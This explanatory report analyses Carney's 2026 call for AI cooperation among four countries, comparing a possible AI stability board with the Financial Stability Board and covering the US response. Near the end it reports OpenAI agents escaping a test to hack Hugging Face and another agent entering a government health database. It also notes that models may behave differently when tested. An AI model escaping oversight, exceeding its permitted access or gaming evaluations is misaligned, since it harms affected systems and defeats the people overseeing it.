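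Access to advanced American models was more contentious. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries or companies outside the United States use them, according to News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). They did not agree on a scheme at the summit, though Macron expected progress within weeks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that the EU's use of the best models was in both America's and Europe's interest, even as the Commission was proposing laws to reduce Europe's reliance on American technology.

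The scheme would have eased the immediate problem but not removed the dependence behind it, since the US government would presumably decide who counted as trusted and could reverse its decisions. One of the scheme's purposes was also to help partners strengthen their cyberdefences against rivals such as China, whereas Carney's four-country call three months later proposed working with China.

Carney raised AI with Trump at the G7 summit in Évian. The two had no formal meeting, but Carney counted "seven or eight discussions" in 36 hours and listed AI among the subjects, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says he had several talks with Trump during G7* (2026). Working with Washington on AI was therefore not a new idea for him in September, although the list of four countries was new.

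### Where the two motives conflict

Carney expressed both fears in Dublin just before the summit. In a speech there, he said sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI". At Trinity College on 13 June, he warned that AI was effectively unregulated, which put children at risk and could lead to cyberattacks on whole systems. He called for countries to share their defences, adopt common standards, and avoid "releasing models that have that power before others are ready" (CP24, *Carney says G7 no longer ‘runs the world or pretends to’*, 2026).

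The American order shows why these demands are hard to combine. In terms of the first demand, the order was exactly what Canada feared. But it was also close to what Carney was asking for in the second, because Washington had held back a powerful model over a security risk. That may be why he was careful to say that nobody had done anything wrong.

But the order based access on nationality rather than on how well prepared people were. Foreign companies that wanted to use the models to find and fix their own vulnerabilities lost access along with any foreign attackers. A rule that followed Carney's safety argument would have given defenders everywhere access first and everyone else access later.

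The same conflict affects domestic policy in Canada and France. They should pay for data centres, support Mistral and Cohere, and try to get competitive models out quickly if the main danger is losing a supplier, but if it is an accident or a wave of attacks, they should want shared tests, and perhaps delays, for any model above a certain level of ability. Each new national developer adds a company that a common rule has to cover, and a government that has invested heavily in one will be reluctant to slow it down.

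For now, the conflict is milder for Canada and France than it would be for the two superpowers. Limits based on what a model can do would affect the strongest American and Chinese developers first and might give Mistral and Cohere time to catch up. Ottawa and Paris therefore lose little by supporting common limits, but Washington can easily dismiss such limits as an attempt to hold back American companies.

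Some policies would serve both aims. A government with its own experts in testing models can judge foreign systems for itself and contribute more to safety talks. The institutes in the 2024 declaration were already based on this reasoning.

The fear of dependence explains the closer partnership between Canada and France better than it explains the four-country call, because asking the United States to cooperate on safety would not make either country less dependent on it. The fear of accidents and attacks explains why Carney named both the United States and China, and his remarks at Trinity College are the best evidence that he had this fear months before September.

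### The middle-powers doctrine

Carney argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that great powers were using trade, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that the old rules no longer protected smaller countries. He said a middle power that negotiates alone with a much stronger country "negotiates from weakness" and ends up competing with other middle powers to be the most accommodating. He wanted middle powers, including Canada, to "combine to create a third path with impact". The full text is in Global News' *Read the full transcript of Carney’s speech to World Economic Forum*.

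By June, Carney thought his middle-powers doctrine was "gaining real traction", and pointed to business and research arrangements that had followed from Canada's agreements with other countries. He made the remark during the same visit to Paris as the security agreement (Gowling, 2026, *Carney says his middle-powers doctrine is 'gaining real traction'*).

Carney's September call for cooperation with the United States and China is an odd fit for this doctrine. In his one sentence on AI at Davos, he said that Canada was working with "like-minded democracies" so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning dominant states and the giant companies that run most of the world's cloud computing. China is not a democracy, and China and the United States are the hegemons he had in mind.

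Other parts of the speech fit the call for cooperation better. Carney also argued for "different coalitions for different issues", accepted that not every partner would share all of Canada's values, and said that Canada had just concluded a strategic partnership with China. The doctrine was a way for weaker countries to gain bargaining power, which is only useful if they then talk to the stronger ones. On this reading, Canada and France would agree on what they want and take it to Washington and Beijing together.

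On 11 June, Carney joined a video call between G7 countries and China about imbalances in the world economy (The Canadian Press, *PM Carney talks trade with G7 allies, China ahead of leaders' summit*, 2026). The International Monetary Fund and France's G7 presidency had both found that the problem could not be solved without China. The same argument applies to AI safety, and it would have been familiar to Carney as a former central banker.

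The coalition's size is the weaker point. Two middle powers have much less to bargain with than ten, and Carney left out obvious partners such as Britain and South Korea. He had also described a more selective approach on 14 June, predicting that some countries would agree to act on AI while others remained laissez-faire, according to The Canadian Press' *Carney says no one country to characterize new world order* (2026). A coalition of countries that already agreed would probably have included more middle powers and might well have left out the United States.

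The call is consistent with the doctrine as a second step, after the middle powers have organised themselves, but when Carney made it in September 2026, only France had joined him.

### An audience at home

The remark may also have been meant for Canadian voters, one of the explanations Li Ruiju gave to Sputnik. It grouped Canada with the two AI superpowers in the same week that Trump's map had shown the country under an American flag.

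Criticism at home also gave Carney a reason to make his next foreign trip sound important. In June, CFJC Today reported that a spokesperson for the leader of the Official Opposition had attacked his visit to Ireland, calling its results "fake agreements" that did nothing for the steel, aluminium, forestry and car workers who were losing their jobs. Membership of a group of four AI leaders sounds more important than a partnership between chambers of commerce.

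However, Carney's office did little to draw voters' attention to the call, before the visit or in its summary afterwards. Asking for American cooperation was also an awkward way to win over Canadians who were angry with Trump. Carney had already made the safety argument to an Irish audience, and the AI partnership with France began under Trudeau.

The Opposition had complained about jobs and non-binding memorandums, so Carney's call was a poor answer. The call was also non-binding, which gave the same critics another example.

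## What form could cooperation between the four countries take?

The easiest form of cooperation would be for governments to tell each other when AI systems fail and to compare their testing methods. Common rules would be much harder, because nobody has agreed on them and most governments have no regulator that could apply them to AI developers.

Carney did not choose between these options on 20 September. But he spent seven years running the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules between countries without a treaty, and he seems to want something like it for AI. The FSB's risk monitoring would transfer to AI fairly well, but its best-known remedy, making the biggest banks hold more capital, would not, because AI developers have no equivalent to absorb the damage when a system goes wrong.

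### Carney's proposals

Little is certain about the global technology stability body that Carney called for in September, beyond its name and general purpose. It is unclear whether he proposed it before or after the four-country call, and so whether he saw the four countries as its founders. Its members, tasks, powers and budget are also unclear. Its name closely resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018, and the resemblance is probably deliberate.

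Carney spoke about AI again on 18 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the annual summit of APEC, a forum of Pacific economies that includes Canada, China and the United States but not France. "The absence of any global governance around AI is an enormous risk," he said, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Carney tells Pacific Rim businesses that China’s growth a model for Canada* (2026). He said that the day before he had shared "a model" for developing this governance with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He did not describe the model, but he may have meant the technology stability body.

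Carney seems to have given the warning at a news conference rather than in his speech to the summit's business leaders. Xinhua's *"Openness, innovation, and cooperation" crucial to Asia-Pacific development, says Canadian PM* (2026) covers that speech and mentions AI only as one of several areas in which Pacific economies had deepened their cooperation. Xinhua, a Chinese state agency, could have left out a warning, but the Canadian account also points to the news conference.

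The Shenzhen remarks named particular dangers, which the four-country call did not. Euronews' *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’* (2026) lists risks to the economy, democracy and human dignity, along with biological hazards. That is a very wide remit. Judging whether a model would help someone grow a pathogen requires different experts from judging its effect on elections, and governments disagree much more about democracy than about pathogens.

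Carney also suggested that cooperation start with developing ways to monitor AI and sharing lessons from incidents. EconoTimes' *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks* (2026) takes these suggestions from an AFP report, which did not specify who would organise the work or how countries would take part.

"Monitoring" could mean testing the models. Each government would run an agreed set of tests on the strongest systems built in its territory, for example to see whether a model can break into a computer network, and share the results with the others. Canada, France and the United States already belong to an international network of government AI testing institutes, launched in November 2024, that has run joint tests. China does not belong to it, so for testing, a four-country arrangement would mostly be a way to bring China in.

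Cooperation could also mean monitoring the AI industry as a whole. Officials would collect figures on, for example, how many banks, hospitals and power companies rely on the same model, and look for where one failure would spread. Carney has previously compared this kind of risk with the model risk that banks face and called for redundancy and diversity in AI infrastructure, as regulators did for banks after the 2008 crisis.

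Sharing lessons from incidents is easier to picture, because airlines have done it for decades. Under international rules first adopted in 1951, the country where an airliner crashes investigates, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft take part. The investigators issue a preliminary report within 30 days and aim to finish the full one within a year. With AI, a hospital might find that its diagnostic system starts making dangerous mistakes after an update. The hospital would tell a national office, which would remove patients' details and trade secrets and alert its counterparts abroad, so that other hospitals could check the same system.

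In Shanghai in May, Miailhe (2026) pointed out that countries had built systems to share information about finance, pandemics and the climate, but not about incidents and near misses involving the most advanced AI models.

In 2026 the Pacific Economic Cooperation Council (PECC) ran an exercise in which about 40 people from government, business, universities and think tanks played regional experts dealing with a fictional AI-enabled disruption to shipping and trade. Participants' concern and estimates of the economic damage rose sharply from the second round, but they did not understand the cause until late in the exercise. PECC concluded that a plan will start too late if it takes effect only once the cause is confirmed. It also found no accepted way to recognise and classify AI incidents.

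One invented scenario played by 40 people is weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the point about classification is well founded. In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, published a common format for reporting AI incidents, but China is not an OECD member. The four governments could start by agreeing on what counts as an incident, which would require little of them and reveal no secrets.

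### How the Financial Stability Board works

The G20 created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in April 2009, during a financial crisis that had spread between countries because their banks were closely linked. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, a smaller body that the G7 had set up ten years earlier and that did not include China, India or Brazil.

The members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) are finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including all four that Carney named, along with institutions such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The FSB also consults about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, according to its *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026). Its chair is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, and its small secretariat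 is in Basel, Switzerland.

The Financial Stability Board's work starts with monitoring. Members pool what they know about debts, prices and links between institutions, and the chair reports the main dangers to the G20. In a two-page letter in August 2026, Andrew Bailey, the chair, warned that "the risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders". *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) reports that he was mainly concerned about cyberattacks, but also pointed to high share prices, heavy borrowing and the growing investments that AI companies and large technology companies make in each other.

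When members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) agree that a danger needs a common response, they settle on a standard. Often a more specialised group drafts it, such as the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks. The FSB decides by consensus, so any large member can block a standard it dislikes.

An FSB standard has no legal force, and the FSB never inspects or fines a bank. Each member has to write the standard into its own rules, which its regulator then applies to its banks.

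The FSB keeps its members roughly in line with its standards through peer review. Officials from other member countries examine how a government has carried out a standard and publish what they find. Members also agree to let the IMF and the World Bank assess their financial systems. The FSB has occasionally gone further and embarrassed non-member countries. In 2011 it named Libya and Venezuela as uncooperative on sharing supervisory information. It has much less influence over its strongest members. The United States repeatedly delayed the last part of Basel III, the bank rules agreed after the financial crisis, and suffered no penalty.

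### How a bank gets on the list

The FSB is best known for its list of global systemically important banks, whose failure would do the most damage to the rest of the world. It published the first list in November 2011, as Carney became chair. The November 2025 list has 29 banks.

Every year the Basel Committee collects figures from the world's largest banks on 13 indicators, grouped under five headings: size, links with other financial institutions, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity, and cross-border business. For each heading, the committee calculates the bank's share of the total for all banks in the sample, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The bank's score is the average of the five shares.

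Here is the calculation for an invented bank:

| Heading | Bank's share of the total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2.0% | 200 |
| Links with other institutions | 1.5% | 150 |
| Difficulty of replacement | 1.0% | 100 |
| Complexity | 1.2% | 120 |
| Cross-border business | 1.8% | 180 |
| **Average** | **1.5%** | **150** |

A bank that scores 130 or more goes on the list, and national supervisors can propose adding one that scores lower. A bank with a score from 130 to 229 must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk. The requirement rises to 1.5% from 230, 2% from 330 and 2.5% from 430. The 3.5% band above that has always been empty and is meant to discourage banks from growing into it.

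The invented bank scores 150, so it must hold the extra 1%. If it has risk-weighted assets of $600 billion, that comes to $6 billion. Large banks must already hold 7% in capital of the highest quality, which is mostly shareholders' money and can absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The bank's total therefore rises from $42 billion to $48 billion.

National regulators can set stricter requirements than the standard. JPMorgan Chase, the only bank in the 2.5% band in 2025, faced a 4.5% surcharge that year under a stricter American formula. The Royal Bank of Canada is in the lowest band, but Canada already requires an extra 1% from its largest banks and applies whichever surcharge is higher. The global listing therefore doesn't increase the capital the bank must hold.

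A four-country agreement on banks would miss some of the most dangerous links in the banking system. Although 19 of the 29 banks on the 2025 list come from the United States, China, France or Canada, the other ten include HSBC, UBS and Deutsche Bank.

### Does the comparison with AI hold?

A supervisor of frontier AI would have far fewer companies to watch than a bank supervisor does, and nearly all of those companies would be American or Chinese. A rule could identify them with a threshold, much as the Basel Committee does with banks. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and it gives the developer extra duties.

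But a bank is easier to control than a model. It has a licence, a head office and accounts, and the regulator can close it. Some AI developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone can then copy and run them. Supervising the developer after that doesn't control the copies. A common rule would have to apply before release, so regulators would have to rely on a prediction of what people will do with the model.

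A bigger difference is that AI has no equivalent of capital. Extra capital protects a bank against almost any loss, whether from bad mortgages, fraud or a war, so regulators don't have to predict the cause. Better security protects an AI model from theft but does nothing about mistaken medical advice, and a filter that blocks questions about pathogens may not stop the model from carrying out a cyberattack. Compulsory insurance could pay victims of smaller accidents but could hardly pay those of a pandemic. An AI stability board would need a separate standard for each danger, and the four governments could easily disagree about which to write first.

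Timing is also a problem. The November 2025 list uses balance sheets from the end of 2024, and the resulting capital requirements take effect in January 2027. That two-year delay is tolerable for banks, which change slowly, but an AI developer can release several generations of models in that time.

#### Who would apply the rules?

The FSB could rely from the start on national regulators with inspectors and legal powers, but an AI board mostly could not. Canada has no regulator for frontier AI, and its last general AI bill died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025. The United States has an office that tests models by agreement with developers but can't order changes. In June, an export-control order stopped Anthropic from serving foreigners, but export controls are a blunt way to enforce a safety standard.

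China is better equipped in that its internet regulator requires public AI services to pass a security assessment before they launch. But much of that assessment concerns political content, which the other three governments would not want in a common standard.

The French government could sign a four-country standard, but it would not be the authority that applies it to Mistral, because the European Commission supervises the developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The EU would therefore need to take part as a fifth member.

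American AI companies have suggested a body to supervise their own industry. Five days before the four-country call, Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that the three companies were developing an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The body would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It might fill the gap in American regulation, and an international board could then deal with it as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) deals with national regulators. However, FINRA is effective because US law requires brokers to join it and a government agency oversees it. An AI body that companies could leave would have little power over them.

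#### What could it measure?

Auditors can check a bank's capital, but nobody has a comparable figure for the danger of an AI model. Elham Tabassi, who led work on AI risk standards at the US standards agency NIST, told Computer Weekly that "the evaluation basis is thin". She said that tests before release do not always predict what a model will do in use, and that some models may behave differently when they are being tested. She wants developers to keep collecting evidence after release. An exchange of incident reports would help them do this.

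Bailey's view matters because he runs the FSB, the institution Carney would be imitating. On 30 September, ten days after the four-country call, he argued that governments need to understand and control powerful AI systems before they take up regulation (Harding, 2026, *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*). He also called for a way to shut systems down (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). His argument counts against copying the whole FSB at once, but it fits well with Carney's two starting points.

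Financial measurements can also miss serious weaknesses. Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of about 11% a few days before it collapsed in 2008. Regulators improved their measures after that, but Credit Suisse, which was on the FSB's list, had capital well above its requirement when it had to be rescued in March 2023. The lack of a good test for AI is therefore a weak argument against having a board, though it is a reason for the board to set modest standards at first.

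#### Secrecy between rivals

The Financial Stability Board has kept working even though its members include rivals such as China, the United States and Russia. They can cooperate because a banking crisis would hurt all of them, and because very little of the information they share has military value.

Frontier AI is different because a test showing that a model can find unknown flaws in software also describes a weapon. If American officials gave Beijing the details, they would reveal either the flaws or what American models can do. Chinese officials would have the same objection to sharing their results with Washington, and neither government would let the other inspect its best models.

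During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit things they could count from a distance. Missile silos were visible to satellites, so the two sides could check an agreement without visiting each other's bases. Large data centres are also visible from space, and they use a great deal of electricity. A four-country group could therefore roughly check how much compute each country is building, but satellite images would not show what anyone is training with it.

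The four governments could still safely exchange test methods without the results, warn each other about accidents without explaining how to reproduce them, and agree on whom to call when an AI system in one country starts to damage another. This is much narrower than "global governance", but it matches what Carney reportedly suggested in Shenzhen.

### The case for an AI stability board

In 2023, Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modeled on the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Financial regulators try to keep the whole system stable without deciding which banks should succeed, and *The AI Power Paradox*, their essay in Foreign Affairs, proposed a "technoprudential" approach that would do the same for AI. With support from national regulators and standards bodies,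 the board would watch for AI disruptions that threaten stability between countries and coordinate the response.

Part of their essay answers the objections above. They expected technology companies to take part directly, because the companies know the most about their own systems and control access to them. This would help with the shortage of expert regulators, but it could let companies shape the rules they have to follow. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had an interest in the industry being included.

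They also did not expect the board to manage the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. They proposed a separate channel for that, closer to arms control. They also proposed a scientific panel to give governments an agreed account of the risks, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate change. Separating these roles makes sense because bank supervisors can work together usefully while their governments are in dispute, partly because they are not expected to resolve the dispute. A four-country group would have to serve as both the technical board and the channel between Washington and Beijing, so a dispute over chips or Taiwan could stop its technical work.

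Bremmer and Suleyman also argued that AI governance has to cover the whole world, since one uncontrolled system anywhere could do harm everywhere. That is a reason to include more than four countries. Global coverage would be hard to achieve through a body that works by consensus and peer review, because the country most likely to cause harm may not care about a bad review.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a tougher method in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify that a country's AI rules and enforcement meet a common standard, and certified countries would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified ones. The threat of losing access to markets would enforce the standard in place of a treaty court. This might persuade a smaller producer, but it would be very hard to use against China or the United States, whose products the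 rest of the world can't easily give up.

In January 2024, Pablo Hernández de Cos, then chair of the Basel Committee, recommended financial coordination as an example for AI. He told the Financial Times that governments were less likely to find the right solution without a coordinated global response, according to Fortune (2024). He also called the degree of coordination in finance "really remarkable" compared with other fields, which suggests it will be difficult to repeat.

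Carney's work on climate disclosure offers a gentler model than the bank list. In December 2015, while he was chair, the FSB set up a task force of companies and investors to decide what firms should disclose about their exposure to climate change. Its recommendations were voluntary at first, but investors began to ask for the disclosures, and several governments, including Britain's, later made them compulsory. AI developers could similarly publish their safety tests and serious incidents in a common format, which regulators, once they existed, could adopt. This would let outsiders compare developers, but it would not stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

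The FSB has already started work on AI in finance. In June 2026 it proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers at financial institutions adopt AI (Investment Week, 2026, *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions*). In October Bailey set out further work on AI, along with work on stablecoins (Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*). The proposed practices are for companies that use AI, so they would affect a bank that buys a model but not the developer that trained it.

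Even so, they are the best evidence that the four governments can agree on something about AI, since all four belong to the FSB. The US government opposes global oversight of AI, but it apparently accepts voluntary guidance for one industry written by that industry's own regulators, since the Federal Reserve has helped to lead this project. Bowman (2026), in *Opening remarks on Sound Practices for Artificial Intelligence*, said that the aim was to finish the report in 2026 as an American contribution to the G20, which the United States chaired that year. The Cambridge-based *AIxGeo Plural Pragmatism Report* (2026) likewise treats sector-by-sector agreement as a practical template for cooperation. Aviation, medicine and electricity also have experienced regulators, and the four countries could work through those before trying to build anything new.

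### Four countries, the G20 or the UN

A technology stability body could start with Carney's four countries, be created through the G20 as the Financial Stability Board (FSB) was, or be part of the United Nations.

| Design | Members | Share of the world's people | What it could build on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-country group | United States, China, France and Canada | Just under a quarter | No joint institution of its own |
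| G20 body | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Well over half | The FSB, for finance only |
| UN body | Up to 193 countries | Nearly everyone | A scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI |

Four governments can meet at short notice and need only each other's agreement. The UN is much slower. Its members agreed in September 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue, took until August 2025 to settle the terms, and planned the first full dialogue for July 2026. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can set rules. But the small group's speed depends on the United States and China. If they disagree, an agreement between France and Canada would matter little, whereas a G20 body could continue work that most of its members supported.

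The four countries have the companies that build the strongest models but lack some of the best people for testing those models. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the most experienced government testing teams in the world, is outside the group, as are South Korea's developers and Taiwan's chipmakers. The UN can recruit scientists from anywhere and has 40 on its panel, but it can't make a company open a model for inspection, while a small group that included the companies' own governments could.

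Carney's list is weakest on legitimacy, because most countries will use AI they did not build and would have no say in rules written by the countries that sell it. In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it, and called for a global framework with independent oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

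Carney knows this argument from finance. At the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, he recalled that Paul Martin, a former Canadian finance minister, had helped to design the G20 after the Asian financial crisis around the most significant economies, "both advanced and emerging" (Prime Minister of Canada, *Prime Minister Carney strengthens trade and investment partnerships*). The Financial Stability Forum had the same narrow membership problem as a four-country group. Its members replaced it with a broader body after 2008, when they needed China and other emerging economies to help repair the financial system.

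Starting with a few countries has worked before, though. In January 1987 the American and British bank regulators, who oversaw the world's two main financial centres, jointly proposed rules on how much capital banks should hold. Japanese and European banks needed access to New York and London, so their regulators had a strong reason to negotiate. The Basel Committee had a common standard by July 1988. More than 100 countries eventually adopted it, and most of them had no part in writing it.

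The equivalent in AI would be an agreement between the United States and China, since other countries want their models and chips. France and Canada could not force such an agreement by withholding access to anything. They could usefully draft the text, host the talks and supply testers whom both sides might accept, but so could Britain, which doesn't claim to be among the four leaders. According to EconoTimes, Britain plans to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027, with the aim of shared principles and standards. If the four governments had the outline of an agreement by then, the G20 would be the obvious place to offer it to other countries.

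## How did Washington respond?

The United States does not seem to have responded to Carney's call. The main news reports of the following days quote nobody at the White House or the State Department on it. A spokesperson may have dismissed it in an answer that the news agencies didn't carry, but if so, the answer had no further effect.

Carney had given American officials little to respond to, since he had apparently sent no invitation and proposed no text. They were also busy with a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, who arrived in Washington three days later.

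The Trump administration nevertheless made clear that it opposed international oversight of AI, rejecting the idea before Carney's call, two days after it and again in November. These statements set out the general American position and were not replies to Carney. Over the same months, Trump became more willing to admit that AI carries risks and to accept some limits on it, but he showed no sign of wanting other countries to help set those limits.

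### Before the call

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had taken the same position abroad for a year. At a UN Security Council meeting in September 2025, he rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In February 2026 he led the American delegation to an AI summit in New Delhi, where he said "We totally reject global governance of AI" hours before leaders were expected to release a joint statement. He added that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control", as AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported.

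In July, AI agents built by OpenAI escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. On Saturday 12 September, in the week before Carney spoke, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking AI companies to slow down. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him.

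Trump's first reaction, on Sunday, was fairly mild. He blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that would not happen, according to *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (Duster, 2026). On Monday 14 September, the day he also posted his map with the US flag across Canada, he published a series of angry posts about AI. He called the idea that AI would take over the world and destroy humanity "a HOAX". He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country had one. An AP report published by ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026), quotes the posts.

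Trump's posts were somewhat inconsistent, since he called the danger a hoax but also took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. He claimed that his administration already had tremendous "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. He had used some of that power in June, when the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to shut off its newest models. He therefore objected to new rules, especially rules that others would help write, rather than to a government stopping a model.

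### At the United Nations

Trump spoke to the UN General Assembly in New York on Tuesday 22 September, two days after the call. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. He also announced that AI was now called "super intelligence", but the leaders who spoke after him continued to say "artificial intelligence". Borenstein (2026) quotes the passage at length in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*.

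Trump, who expects AI to be bigger than the industrial revolution, said, "I'm not going to stifle growth." But he also said that the United States would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice and keep its lead safely and responsibly, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The Justice Department is an odd choice because it prosecutes crimes and brings lawsuits, mostly after the harm is done. It could punish a company whose system broke into a hospital network, but it would be badly placed to find out beforehand that the system could do it.

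Kratsios told the Security Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". France, which held the Council's presidency, had convened ministers for the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) summed up the American message to other countries as "don't do it".

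Kratsios also said in his speech that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a New York University review of the week. That position still allows dialogue, so Carney could have hoped for that much. Officials from the four governments could meet to compare their testing methods, but a joint body that told companies what to do would be the kind of governance Kratsios warned against.

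It is unclear whether Carney asked for regulation, which Kratsios had ruled out, or only for a framework, some version of which might have been within the limit the United States had set. But on the day of Trump's speech, Carney also signed a joint statement by about 20 countries that raised the possibility of an international institution for AI. An American official who feared that talks would lead to governance could have cited that statement.

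### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

On Sunday 4 October, Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force". He had met the heads of the largest American AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that he does so with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026) in the Washington Examiner.

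Trump said the AI task force was meant to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. The list in Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) does not include foreign governments.

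Clayton's appointment is slightly more encouraging for Carney than the force's name suggests. From 2017 to 2020 Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets and is a member of the Financial Stability Board (FSB). Carney chaired the FSB for the first part of that time. The Treasury, which Bessent heads, is also a member. So two of the people Trump chose know how regulators can coordinate across borders without a treaty, though that doesn't mean either of them wants to try it with AI.

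In September, Trump wrote that the only guardrail needed was himself. Seven weeks later, in early November, he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

On 19 November, Trump then limited the concession. He told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The day before, in Shenzhen, Carney had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk".

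Politicians who dislike regulation usually call it excessive or burdensome. Trump's word, "robust," is praise, so taken literally he was objecting to rules strong enough to work, though that may read too much into a spoken remark. The two November statements are compatible if he will accept light rules that the United States writes for itself and can drop when China gets close.

The change still matters because a government that thinks the danger is a hoax has nothing to negotiate about, while one that wants to manage "bad elements" might have a reason to hear how others manage theirs. But the change was only in the view of the risk. Trump's position on international control in November was the same as the one Kratsios had taken in New Delhi in February.

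### The argument about China

Trump's main argument is that limits on AI would let China overtake the United States. On 14 September, he wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that "the only one that is happy about it is China".

The fear has some basis. Despite the American companies' heavy funding, their best model was only slightly ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. If only the American companies had to stop for six months, China might well catch up.

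Altman answered this in a post that same weekend. He wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and that the companies would need their government's help with "international coordination". The second point is stronger, because Trump's argument works against rules that bind only American companies but much less well against rules that also bind Chinese companies, as a four-country agreement would aim to do. His September remarks offer no real answer to the case for such an agreement, apart from calling it a globalist scheme.

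A better American objection is that a joint rule might bind the two sides unequally. If an American company broke it, employees might talk to reporters, and competitors and state governments could sue. A Chinese company that broke it with its government's approval would be much harder to catch. The United States could therefore keep an agreement that China ignored.

That makes verification the central problem. Amodei told the Security Council that countries need ways to assess the strongest models and verify that others are keeping their commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would not set the United States back in its race with China, because neither country's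 companies make money from helping people build these weapons.

All of this assumes that the risk is real. Trump said it isn't, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks the fears are overblown. Trump phoned him on 14 September while Huang was recording a podcast, and the two agreed on speakerphone that people were being too alarmist. Huang has a financial interest in this view, because a slowdown would leave Nvidia with unsold chips. But if he is right, even a perfectly enforced agreement would have drawbacks and no benefit.

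At the UN, Trump tried to discredit the people warning about AI by saying they were the same people who had claimed that global warming would kill everyone in 12 years. He was referring to a 2018 UN report, which, as Borenstein pointed out, contains no such prediction. The report said the world was about 12 years from passing 1.5 degrees of warming. The comparison also fails because several of the most prominent warnings about AI in September came from people who were building it.

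Trump found those people suspicious for a different reason. He asked when in the history of business the leaders of an industry had called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, did something close to that when it supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under the Food and Drug Administration. Its main rivals complained that the law would lock in its lead. Amodei and Altman may have a similar motive, since rules that a large company can afford may keep smaller ones out. But that would be a reason to write the rules carefully and to have someone other than the companies write them.

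On the day Kratsios spoke, the Australian prime minister disclosed another incident, in which an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation. People who doubt that AI will destroy humanity could still want an agreement to address such incidents.

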